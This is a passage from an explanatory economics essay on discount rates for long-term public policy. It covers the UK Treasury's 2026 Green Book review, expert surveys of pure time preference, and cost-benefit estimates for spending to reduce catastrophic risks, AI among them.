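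Special ties also fit a constant discount rate badly. They might justify extra weight for people now alive, and perhaps for their children and grandchildren. But a δ of 1% keeps reducing the weight given to later people long after any such tie has faded, so that people 1,100 years from now count for 37% as much as people 1,000 years from now. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends discounting for kinship against Parfit's objections in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022). He finds several limits to the approach but thinks they mostly don't apply to decisions that concern the global community as a whole, such as climate policy. Even then, kinship would have to keep weakening at the same yearly rate to support a constant δ.

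Arrow's other objection was that a zero rate demands too much saving. The problem is easiest to see in an economy where capital earns a fixed return ρ and all growth comes from investment. If people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at sρ a year. On the best path, the return equals the Ramsey rate, so ρ = δ + μsρ. Rearranging gives

s = (ρ − δ) / (μρ)

**Share of income the present generation should save if capital earns 4% (own arithmetic)**

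| δ | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 0.5% | 87.5% | 58% | 44% | 29% |
| 2% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |

Under Stern's values, people in this economy would have to save 97.5% of their income. If δ and the hazard were both zero and μ were 1, they would save everything, and nobody would ever consume anything. Arrow calculated, on assumptions he found plausible, that people would save over two-thirds. Greaves thinks the complaint that this is too much saving is more persuasive than the similar complaint that utilitarians ask the rich to give away too much, because the people who gain from the saving will be richer than those who make the sacrifice.

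But much of the problem comes from μ. Raising it from 1 to 3 cuts the savings rate by two-thirds, far more than raising δ from zero to 0.5%. The model also leaves out technical progress, which makes later people richer even if no one saves for them. In 2008, Stern, Simon Dietz and Cameron Hepburn pointed out that more technical progress lowers the optimal savings rate.

The worry about excessive sacrifice returns in another form when the benefit is preventing extinction. A higher μ still makes each further cut in present consumption more painful, but it no longer shrinks the benefit on the assumption that later people will be rich. If δ is zero and the future is long, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify an enormous sacrifice. J. Paul Kelleher would keep δ at zero in the calculation and deal with unfair burdens in a separate decision. Freeman and Groom see the appeal but doubt that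 governments would reliably make the second decision. They regard a small positive δ as a rough safeguard, which is one of their reasons for keeping the Treasury's 0.5%.

They also offer a more everyday puzzle. In a society with no growth or risk, a planner with a zero discount rate is indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in a thousand years. Most people would surely build it now. At 0.5%, the planner prefers today's hospital to one built later, but considers it no better than two identical hospitals in 140 years, which is hardly more convincing. Stern's extinction hazard would also favour the earlier hospital, because there may be no patients later.

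Tjalling Koopmans raised a mathematical problem with counting every year equally. If humanity lasts for ever, a world where everyone has a good life and a world where everyone has a barely tolerable one both have infinite total welfare, so comparing totals cannot show which is better. Koopmans proved in 1960 that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few natural-looking conditions must discount later welfare. One of these conditions is continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in welfare should not cause jumps in the ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson later showed that a complete ranking can treat all dates equally if it gives up Koopmans's continuity condition.

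Dasgupta's more practical reply is that any positive rate, however small, satisfies the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to choose 1% over a billionth of 1%. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction also makes expected welfare finite, without any pure time preference, as long as there is some limit on how good a single year can be.

A last argument for discounting welfare is that a democracy should respect its citizens' preferences, and their saving and borrowing show that they care less about later welfare. Weitzman called it "paternalistic" of Stern to overrule them. But someone who spends too much at 30 mostly harms themselves at 60, whereas a government that discounts the next century's welfare harms people who have no vote. Robert Solow likewise accepted that individuals are impatient but thought that people deciding together, "in solemn conclave assembled", should act as if the discount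 rate on welfare were zero.

### Surveys of δ

These arguments have not settled the matter among experts. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on social discounting, and asked what values an international organisation should use for projects with effects more than a century away. The most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority of high answers raised the mean to 1.1%. About 38% of the answers were between zero and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues concluded that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been wrong to report a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero.

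Their question used "utility discount rate" as another name for pure time preference, so some respondents may have included the chance of extinction, as Stern did. If so, the answers somewhat overstate how many experts would discount welfare solely because of when it occurs.

Nesje and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers to choose a value for δ alone, and the median answer was zero and the mean 0.9%. When the philosophers chose δ and μ together for Nordhaus's model, their median choices were 0.075% for δ and 1.25 for μ. Freeman and Groom's survey for the Treasury found a median of 0.5% across all respondents and 0.1% among those they classed as experts.

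A laboratory study produced a very different estimate of δ, 3.84%. In *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026) asked 441 students in Hamburg, Bremen and Exeter to act as social planners. Each student made 18 sets of choices between public projects with benefits now and projects with benefits later. The projects affected private consumption and either forests or air quality. The researchers varied how fast each of these would grow or decline, to separate δ from the effect of growing richer.

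**What the survey answers imply for future life-years (own arithmetic)**

| Respondents | δ | Weight of a life-year a century away | Limit on the value of the whole future, in present years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Philosophers, median | 0% | 100% | none |
| Treasury survey, expert median | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| Discounting scholars, median | 0.5% | 61% | 200 |
| Discounting scholars, mean | 1.1% | 33% | 91 |
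| Students in the laboratory | 3.84% | 2% | 26 |

Freeman and Groom, one of whom worked on the experiment, call a rate of this size "extremely high" compared with expert opinion. Other studies that ask people to choose for society tend to find rates near 1% or below. The students also reacted differently to decline than to growth, and Disque and colleagues think this loss aversion justifies lower discount rates overall than the standard model gives. Students at three universities may not resemble the wider public. Their choices also concerned incomes, trees and clean air, and a person could be impatient for all of those without thinking that a death matters less because it comes later.

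## The UK Treasury's catastrophe allowance and its 2026 review

The Stern Review discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction. The UK Treasury's allowance for "catastrophic risk" was 1% a year, ten times as large. It was part of the Green Book's standard discount rate of 3.5%, which applied from 2003 until the Treasury cut it to 3% in the autumn of 2026. The cut followed an independent review by Freeman and Groom, who proposed keeping the 1% allowance but giving it a meaning unrelated to extinction.

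### What the 1% contained

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force just before the change, adds a term L for catastrophic risk to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + 2% = 3.5%

The 0.5% is pure time preference and the 2% is the wealth term. L is an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unrelated to the project. It also includes a small premium because public projects tend to bring larger benefits when incomes are higher.

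HM Treasury describes the 1% catastrophe allowance as a probability. If it were the yearly probability of human extinction, humanity would have a 26% chance of dying out within 30 years and a 63% chance within a century. The expected toll would be 80 million deaths a year, more than the 60 million a year now from all causes (own arithmetic).

The Treasury is unlikely to have meant L, its catastrophe allowance, as the probability of human extinction. It warned officials that catastrophic risk differs between countries, so aid projects might need a different rate, whereas human extinction would end every country at once. According to Freeman and Groom, L combined existential risk with individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

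Of these, only existential risk belongs in the catastrophe hazard, h. If a new technology makes a railway useless after 40 years, the railway's benefits shrink, but the lives of the people who would have used it are worth as much as before.

The mixture had its largest effect on health, where the Treasury dropped the wealth term and discounted future life-years at δ + L, or 1.5%. L made up two-thirds of that rate. At a δ of 0.5% alone, one life-year every year forever has a present value of 200 life-years. Adding Stern's hazard of 0.1% lowers this to 167, while adding L instead lowers it to 67 (own arithmetic).

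### Lower rates for later years

The Treasury applied 3.5% only to the first 30 years, then 3% from year 31 to year 75 and 2.5% from year 76 to year 125. The health rate fell in the same proportions, from 1.5% to 1.286% and then 1.071%. Each rate applied only to the years in its own band, so a benefit in year 100 was discounted for 30 years at the first rate, 45 at the second and 25 at the third.

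The rates fall because nobody knows the future values of their components. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 4%. The weight on a later benefit is then the average of two discount factors. After ten years the average is 0.75, equivalent to a constant rate of 2.95%. After 100 years it is 0.079, equivalent to 2.57%, and after 200 years the equivalent rate is 2.34% (own arithmetic). As with doubt about δ, the lower rate has more influence on the average as the horizon lengthens.

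Britain introduced its declining schedule of discount rates in 2003, and many other governments followed. Freeman and Groom thought the schedule needed revision because it came from old models that used historic US interest rates. They made new estimates using British consumption between 1830 and 2025. Ordinary swings in growth were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. The case for a decline depends on the possibility that growth settles at a lower level for a long time, and many people in their survey expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The new estimates support a fall in the discount rate of 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, compared with a full point in the old schedule, and little more after that.

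The old standard and health discount schedules both stopped at year 125. At the health rates, one life-year in each of those 125 years had a total present value of about 60 life-years. Extending the schedule for ever at its last rate would have raised this only to about 79 (own arithmetic). The rates therefore limited the value of the future much more than the stopping point did.

For projects with effects beyond 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation with pure time preference (δ) set to zero. HM Treasury attributed this test to the Stern Review's ethical case against pure time preference, and treated the difference between the two results as an estimate of the wealth that pure time preference transfers from future people to present ones. The test rate began at 3% and fell in steps to 0.86% after year 300. At these rates, a benefit of £1 million in year 300 counted for £3,500.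 The test kept the full catastrophe allowance (L), so even officials who accepted Stern's ethical case had to use a hazard rate ten times his.

### A new meaning for L

Freeman and Groom changed most of the components of the discount rate and recommended 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5% until year 75 and 2.25% until year 125.

**The standard discount rate for the first 30 years**

| Component | Old | Proposed |
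|---|---:|---:|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wealth term, μg | 2% | 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before L | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and recent growth has been slower. Without L, the proposed components add up to 1.875%. Freeman and Groom set this part of the rate at 2%, after comparing it with the return on inflation-protected government bonds, their survey answers and the practice of other countries.

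The new term for rare disasters covers deep slumps that people survive. An extra pound is worth more to people who have become poor, so the chance of a slump raises the expected value of a future pound and lowers the discount rate. If there were a 1% chance each year of a slump that cuts consumption by 30%, and μ were 1.25, an extra pound in the slump would be worth 0.7^(−1.25), or 1.56 times as much as usual. This would raise the expected value of next year's pound by 0.56% and lower the rate by about 0.56 percentage points (own arithmetic), close to the half-point that Freeman and Groom propose.

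The proposed formula therefore reverses the effect of catastrophe risk on the value of future benefits. The old formula gave them less weight because there might be nobody to receive them, whereas the proposed one gives a guaranteed future benefit more weight because the people who receive it might be poor.

L becomes a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. Suppose consumption next year is equally likely to be 10% above or 10% below its usual level. A railway that brings £110 of benefits in the good case and £90 in the bad one averages £100, but it brings more when people need it less. With μ at 1.25, it is worth about 1.2% less than a certain £100. A scheme that brings nothing in the good case and £200 in the bad one also averages £100, but is worth about 12% more than a certain £100 (own arithmetic).

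An older argument, the Arrow–Lind theorem, holds that governments can ignore this risk because they spread it over so many projects and people. Freeman and Groom find the theorem difficult to defend on recent evidence. Evidence on the size of the premium is mixed. Economic theory, with rare disasters included, supports about 0.5%, while market returns suggest 1.9%. For the market figure, Freeman and Groom start with the extra return of 5% to 5.5% that investors expect from British shares. They reduce it to about 4.25%, partly because investors need compensation for taxes and trading costs that a government does not face. They then multiply by 0.45, because returns on public projects move less than half as much as the stock market. Survey answers were close to 1%, the figure Freeman and Groom chose.

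The proposed L is the same size as the old one, but it does not imply any probability of extinction. The proposal moves obsolescence into the forecast of each project's benefits and drops individual mortality. Neither L nor δ has a separate term for extinction. Omitting extinction matters little for most projects, since a hazard of 0.1% a year would reduce the value of a benefit a century away by only about 10%.

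Freeman and Groom would also abolish the separate health rate. Officials would convert each year's health effects into money, then discount them like anything else. A possible default is for the money value of a life-year to rise by around 2% a year, which amounts to discounting life-years at about 1% for the first 30 years, 0.5% until year 75 and 0.25% after that. A life-year a century away would then count for 0.56 of one today, compared with 0.28 under the old health rates (own arithmetic).

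The weight of 0.56 is probably too high. The standard rate declines because growth may be slow, and in that case the money value of a life-year would also rise more slowly. If that value rises by 1.5% a year, in line with forecast growth, the weight is 0.34 (own arithmetic). Freeman and Groom want further research on how fast the value of health rises with income. Over a century, that rate affects the weight more than the cut from 3.5% to 3% does.

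### Beyond 125 years

After year 125, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop using set discount rates and carry out an explicit welfare analysis, which forecasts how well off people would be with and without the project and values the difference directly. Their main reason is that errors in the rate compound. An error of half a percentage point changes the weight of a benefit by a factor of 1.6 after one century and 4.5 after three (own arithmetic). They recommend the same approach for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to change the course of the economy. In a passage on the environment, they prefer real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, for irreversible losses such as extinction.

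An explicit analysis would let officials count losses beyond year 125, but they would still need a δ, a hazard and a loss horizon.

Freeman and Groom would also drop the test that sets δ to zero. They argue that a present value should be a single number reflecting the Treasury's best view of social welfare. They would instead have officials publish the undiscounted benefits of a long project year by year, and discuss fairness between generations separately.

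This could work well for a reservoir, since a minister can see from a list of benefits who gains and when. It is less useful for extinction, because the list has no natural end and its total depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops. The case for a single number is also weaker when experts disagree about it. Freeman and Groom give the plausible values of δ as "0 or 0.5%". A life-year 300 years away has full weight at 0 and a weight of 0.22 at 0.5% (own arithmetic), and readers could not see that difference from a single present value.

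### What the Treasury accepted

The Treasury accepted most of the review, though it did not have to. The new rate already appears in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a written exchange about Britain's agreement to pay Mauritius over 99 years. The opposition MP Alex Burghart asked how the new rate, announced on 7 September, affected the cost. The minister Uma Kumaran replied that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money and that only the discount rate had changed. If the payments were equal every year, their present value would be about £2.9 billion at the old rates and £3.3 billion at the rates Freeman and Groom proposed (own arithmetic).

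On 28 October the Treasury updated the online edition of *The Green Book* (2013) with its new approach to discounting. It also published a 19-page response to the review that day, as EconoTimes reported in *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, then confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The accepted changes include a review of the rate every five years.

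The effect on medicine is less certain. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion, the health economist Hayden Holmes says it is unclear what principle underlies the rate used by NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service. Holmes also doubts that people treat health like money, since they cannot save or trade it, and many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later in life.

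### A lower rate for social insurance

Freeman and Groom proposed an exception to the 3% headline rate for "social insurance" projects, which protect society from disaster and bring most of their benefits when the economy is in severe decline. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures to avert the largest terrorist attacks. With the Treasury's permission, a department could use an L of −0.5% instead of 1%, so the rate would start at 1.5%, fall to 1% at year 31 and reach 0.75% at year 76.

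For a benefit in year 100, the proposed standard weight is 1/(1.03^30 × 1.025^45 × 1.0225^25), or 0.078. The social-insurance weight is 1/(1.015^30 × 1.01^45 × 1.0075^25), or 0.339, more than four times as much.

**Weight today of one unit of benefit in a later year (own arithmetic from the published rates)**

| Schedule | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 | Year 125 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old standard | 0.709 | 0.356 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
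| Old test with δ = 0 | 0.744 | 0.412 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Proposed standard | 0.744 | 0.412 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
| Old health | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.276 | 0.211 |
| Proposed social insurance | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.339 | 0.281 |

The proposed standard rates give almost the same weights as the old test with δ at zero. Although δ is back at 0.5%, slower growth and the allowance for rare disasters offset the increase. The social-insurance rate equals the old health rate for the first 30 years, but for an unrelated reason.

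Many economists would let the risk premium vary much more widely between projects. In Freeman and Groom's survey, 11 of the 12 respondents they classed as experts favoured this, but only three of the 12 from government did. Some respondents feared that departments would manipulate the categories. Norway let premiums differ between projects from 1999 to 2014, then stopped, partly because officials had applied them inconsistently. Freeman and Groom therefore limited exceptions to social insurance and to projects with good evidence for their own premium.

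### Why the insurance argument stops short of extinction

The case for the lower rate depends on the catastrophe leaving survivors who are poor. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved, 18 times as much after a fall of 90%, and over 300 times as much after a fall of 99% (own arithmetic). The figure rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, but this doesn't justify a still lower rate for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from, say, a food stockpile.

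If a programme prevents extinction, for example by stopping a pandemic that would have killed everyone, the people it saves go on living at ordinary incomes, so an extra pound is worth no more to them than before. They and later generations gain years of life, which an appraiser has to count directly.

The insurance argument also fails for lives saved in smaller disasters. Suppose a slump halves everyone's income, so that each pound is worth 2.4 times as much to them. If a year of life is as good for them as before, the amount they would pay for an extra year falls by the same factor, and the two changes cancel. A lower discount rate can therefore be right for the incomes that pandemic preparedness protects even if it isn't right for the lives it saves.

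Officials could easily make a mistake by combining two of the proposals. If they let the money value of a life-year rise by 2% a year and discount it at the social-insurance rates, a life-year a century away would count about 2.5 times as much as one today (own arithmetic). Life-years would count for more the later they occur, for no ethical reason. To avoid this, officials would have to use a lower money value for a life-year in the futures where people are poor.

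A lower rate is also a clumsy way to value protection against a near-term disaster, because its effect builds up slowly. Over five years, cutting the rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the weight of a benefit by less than 8%. But if a pandemic in the fifth year cuts consumption by 30%, an extra pound will be worth 56% more to the survivors (own arithmetic). Freeman and Groom accept that appraisers can in principle adjust the benefits, rather than the discount rate, for risk, and that would be more accurate for a near-term disaster.

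For the life-years lost in extinction, the wealth term, the rare-disaster term and L all drop out of the proposed rate, leaving a δ of 0.5% plus any background hazard from other causes. A life-year a century away then has a weight of 0.61, or 0.55 with Stern's 0.1% added (own arithmetic). Both weights are well above the 0.34 for social insurance, even though the social-insurance rate is meant to favour protection against catastrophe.

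An explicit welfare analysis would count these losses better, but the proposed rules might not require one. They call for it when a project is very large or has effects beyond 125 years. A cheap ten-year programme that slightly reduces the risk of extinction seems to meet neither condition, unless officials count the future generations it might save among its effects.

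## Shulman and Thornley: counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley find that a ten-year package of measures to prevent catastrophes passes a standard US cost-benefit analysis even if only Americans alive today are counted. They wanted an argument that a democratic government could use, because they think voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that counting all future people could justify.

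### From a century of risk to a sum of money

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which need not cause extinction. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a risk of 17%. A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade gives the same total.

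They expect the world to have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans face the same odds as everyone else, each has a 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade. The figure falls to about 1% after allowing for Americans who will die of other causes, which is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

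Ord's figures don't quite fit this use, because his estimates for AI and pandemics cover events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. AI could conceivably do that without killing 5 billion people, so his AI figure may be too high here. His pandemic figure is too low, because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions but that humanity recovers from.

The package includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley put its cost at $319.6 billion over the decade and round this up to $400 billion. They judge that it would cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. The rest of the calculation depends on this estimate, but they have no model of how much each measure would contribute to it.

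Cutting catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, for a total of $1.27 trillion. The $7 million figure is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for the value of a statistical life in 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million.

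They then assume that the government pays the whole cost today and that all the benefit arrives in ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the present value is $1.27 trillion divided by 1.07^10, or $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Counting only those people leaves $517 billion, still more than the cost.

### The official American rates

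The 7% rate comes from Circular A-94, *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Public projects displace private investment, so OMB based its base-case rate on the estimated average pre-tax return on that investment. In the Ramsey rule, 7% is a value of r taken from markets, with no separate figure for pure time preference or for the chance of extinction.

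A second document, Circular A-4, covers regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 it replaced these with a single rate of 2%, which it planned to update every three years, according to OMB's *Current and Historical Estimates of the Social Rate of Time Preference* (2023). The National Law Review reported that the rate was lower for distant effects, falling to 1.1% for those in 2164.

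The 2% rate lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump directed OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version (executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February. In April its director, Russell Vought, also restored the 1992 rules for spending programmes (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

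OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March 2026, but only for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies. The memoranda OMB published up to 24 June 2026 make no further change to the rates for regulations or public investment. Joseph Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still supports a revision, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026).

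Shulman and Thornley chose a 7% discount rate as a deliberately harsh test. Because their package is mostly public spending, 7% is now also the standard rate for it.

### The package at 2%, 3% and 7%

The discount factors over ten years are 0.82 at 2%, 0.74 at 3% and 0.51 at 7%. The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times as large at 2% as at 7%.

Shulman and Thornley also check their result by valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000 instead of valuing whole lives. This gives a lower total, because $7 million per life works out to nearly $160,000 for each of the 44 years that an average American has left (own arithmetic).

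**Present value of the package's benefits, in billions of dollars, against a cost of $400 billion (own arithmetic, except the first three figures at 7%)**

| Who counts, and at what price | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All Americans, $7 million a life | 1,042 | 945 | 646 |
| Americans alive today, $7 million a life | 834 | 756 | 517 |
| All Americans, $100,000 a life-year | 665 | 603 | 412 |
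| Americans alive today, $100,000 a life-year | 532 | 482 | 329 |

If each life is valued at $7 million, the package's benefits exceed its cost at every official discount rate. They would fall below the cost only if the rate exceeded 12%, or nearly 10% if only people alive today count. The rate changes the result only in the bottom row, where the package passes at 3% but fails at 7%. Even at 7%, the benefits of $329 billion would just cover the unrounded cost of $319.6 billion.

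American analysts often use a lower threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life. Using it would halve the values in the last two rows, and the package would fail at all three rates. Shulman and Thornley reply that the threshold dates from the mid-1990s and that adjusting it for inflation and growth since then would raise it above $100,000.

The discount rate matters even this much only because of the assumed timing of the costs and benefits. If both were spread evenly over the decade, discounting would shrink them by the same proportion, and the benefits would be 3.2 times the cost at any discount rate (own arithmetic). Shulman and Thornley also hold the value of a life constant for ten years. If it rose by 2% a year with incomes, the benefit at a 7% discount rate would be $788 billion instead of $646 billion (own arithmetic).

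Continuing to discount after the date of the catastrophe gives a less favourable result. The calculation discounts the value of a statistical life only once, over the ten years before the death, because that value is a single sum. The life-year check likewise gives full weight to every year after a rescue. But OMB tells agencies to discount all future benefits, including those without a money value. If remaining lifetimes are spread evenly from 0 to 88 years, discounting each year separately reduces the $412 billion to about $115 billion. The equivalent figures are about $300 billion at 3% and $400 billion at 2% (own arithmetic).

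Under that method, the package at best breaks even. But the method undervalues future life-years unless it also raises the price of a life-year as incomes grow. People put a higher monetary value on health as they get richer, which is why Britain discounts health more slowly than money.

### How far ahead the count reaches

Counting only people alive today limits the loss horizon to the rest of their lives. It also limits the risk window, because these people grow older and die while the danger continues.

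Suppose a population stays the same size, everyone lives to 80 and ages are spread evenly. If a catastrophe strikes today, all the lost years belong to people alive today. If it strikes in ten years, their share is 77%, close to the 80% that Shulman and Thornley calculate for the United States. After 40 years it is 25%, and after 80 years it is zero. A small yearly risk that lasted forever would therefore take only about 27 times as many expected years of life from people alive today as one year of that risk now, and a third of that loss would come from the first decade (own arithmetic). A 3.75% discount rate would produce the same limit, but here the limit comes entirely from counting only people alive today.

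Person-affecting views in population ethics hold that making people happy matters, but that creating happy people matters much less or not at all. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated what reducing extinction risk is worth on such a view.

Lewis started with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If extinction happened immediately, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a $1 billion project that would reduce one year's risk by a hundredth. The project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves about 247,000 life-years at roughly $4,000 each (own arithmetic). Lewis used ranges for his inputs instead of single figures, and got a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year,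 with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

At that price, Lewis thought, reducing extinction risk is worse value than the best global health programmes but better value than extra health spending in rich countries. He assumed a 1% risk, which is low compared with Ord's estimates. He also assumed how much the $1 billion project would reduce the risk, and his result is no more reliable than that guess.

The Shulman and Thornley package costs about $49,000 per American life-year saved, before discounting. If victims everywhere count, and each loses 32.5 years as in Lewis's estimate, the cost falls to about $2,500 per life-year (own arithmetic). Counting everyone instead of only Americans changes the result by a factor of 20, far more than any official discount rate does. OMB asks analysts to focus on American citizens and to report effects abroad separately.

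Lewis describes a second person-affecting view, which counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. Planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is wrong on this view, because it will kill people who would have existed anyway. The loss horizon is still one lifetime, since the victims' possible descendants don't count, but the risk window has no limit. It is hard to say who these people are, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed either way.

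A short loss horizon also changes how dangers compare. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century but only a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential, because he expects people would recover from most such wars. AI, at 10%, is twice as great a danger as nuclear war when measured by the chance of billions of deaths, but a hundred times as great when measured by the chance of losing the whole future.

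Another example is a well-stocked refuge, which might hold a few thousand people who could later rebuild civilisation. Its value is almost nil if only present lives count, but potentially enormous if later generations count too. Shulman and Thornley would justify such projects by what living people are willing to pay for their descendants' sake. If that came to $5 a year for each American, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Future people's interests would still not count directly, so the budget would depend on how much the present generation cared about them.

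### The thin margin

Ord's estimates cover a century, and the risk need not be the same in every decade. Shulman and Thornley concede that the worst period for AI and engineered pandemics may be more than ten years away, but reply that people will probably be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the greater danger. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, spreading the century's risk evenly across decades understates the risk this decade.

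Lewis points out that a later danger counts for less when only people alive today matter, because many of them will have died before it arrives. The calculated benefit depends on the cut of 0.1 points, not directly on the 1.85% figure. But the lower the decade's risk, the harder that cut is to achieve. If AI posed no risk before 2035, the risk from the other two dangers would total about 0.8%, and the package would have to remove an eighth of it (own arithmetic).

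At a 7% discount rate, the benefit to Americans alive today exceeds the cost by less than a third. The package would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.1. Shulman and Thornley respond that they chose nearly every input to make the test harder to pass. Their best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% rate, the benefits to all Americans are $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the improvement comes from the larger cut in risk, which is also the input with the least evidence.

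A package can also pass as a whole while some of its parts fail. Breaking down the costs shows where the margin is thin.

**What each part must achieve to justify its cost at 7% and $7 million a life, counting all Americans (own arithmetic)**

| Danger | Ten-year cost | Cut in risk needed | Share of that danger's risk this decade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineered pandemics | $300 billion | 0.046 points | 15% |
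| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

Pandemic measures account for 94% of the money and need to remove about 15% of pandemic risk, or somewhat less if Ord's figure is too low for this purpose. The AI work needs to remove only about one part in 700 of the risk from AI. If that risk were a tenth of what the even spread implies for this decade, a 1.5% reduction would be enough. Nobody has shown that $10 billion of research would achieve this, but the target is far easier than the one for pandemics.

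Shulman and Thornley separately defend the pandemic spending by citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument relies on an event that has already happened and would work even if a catastrophe that kills billions were impossible.

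A smaller country could not justify the package on its own. If Britain, with about 69 million people, valued each life at £2 million, the benefit to its own citizens would be £77 billion before discounting (own arithmetic), far less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which could also justify projects too expensive for the United States alone.

Shulman and Thornley expect that spending more than cost-benefit analysis supports would add little safety, partly because measures overlap. Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 10% chance of starting and, if it starts, a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point. They conclude that an ordinary cost-benefit policy would achieve nearly as much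 as a longtermist one, but this depends on how quickly returns diminish across the whole budget, which they do not estimate. Testing one fixed package cannot show how much a government should spend in total, a question the economist Charles Jones addresses with a model of AI risk.

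## Charles Jones: how much to spend on AI's existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) works out what share of its income a society should spend each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Like Shulman and Thornley, he counts only people alive today in his main calculation.

Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but Jones assumes 1%.

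### One risk and one chance to reduce it

In the model, the risk strikes once, after T years, or not at all. Until then people spend a share s of their income on reducing it. Jones writes the risk as δ, but δ already stands for pure time preference, so here it is p:

p = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−ks)]

Without any spending, the risk is p₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The effectiveness of spending, k, equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on reducing it.

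At baseline, T is ten years, p₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it only to 0.625%. These effectiveness figures are assumptions with no data behind them.

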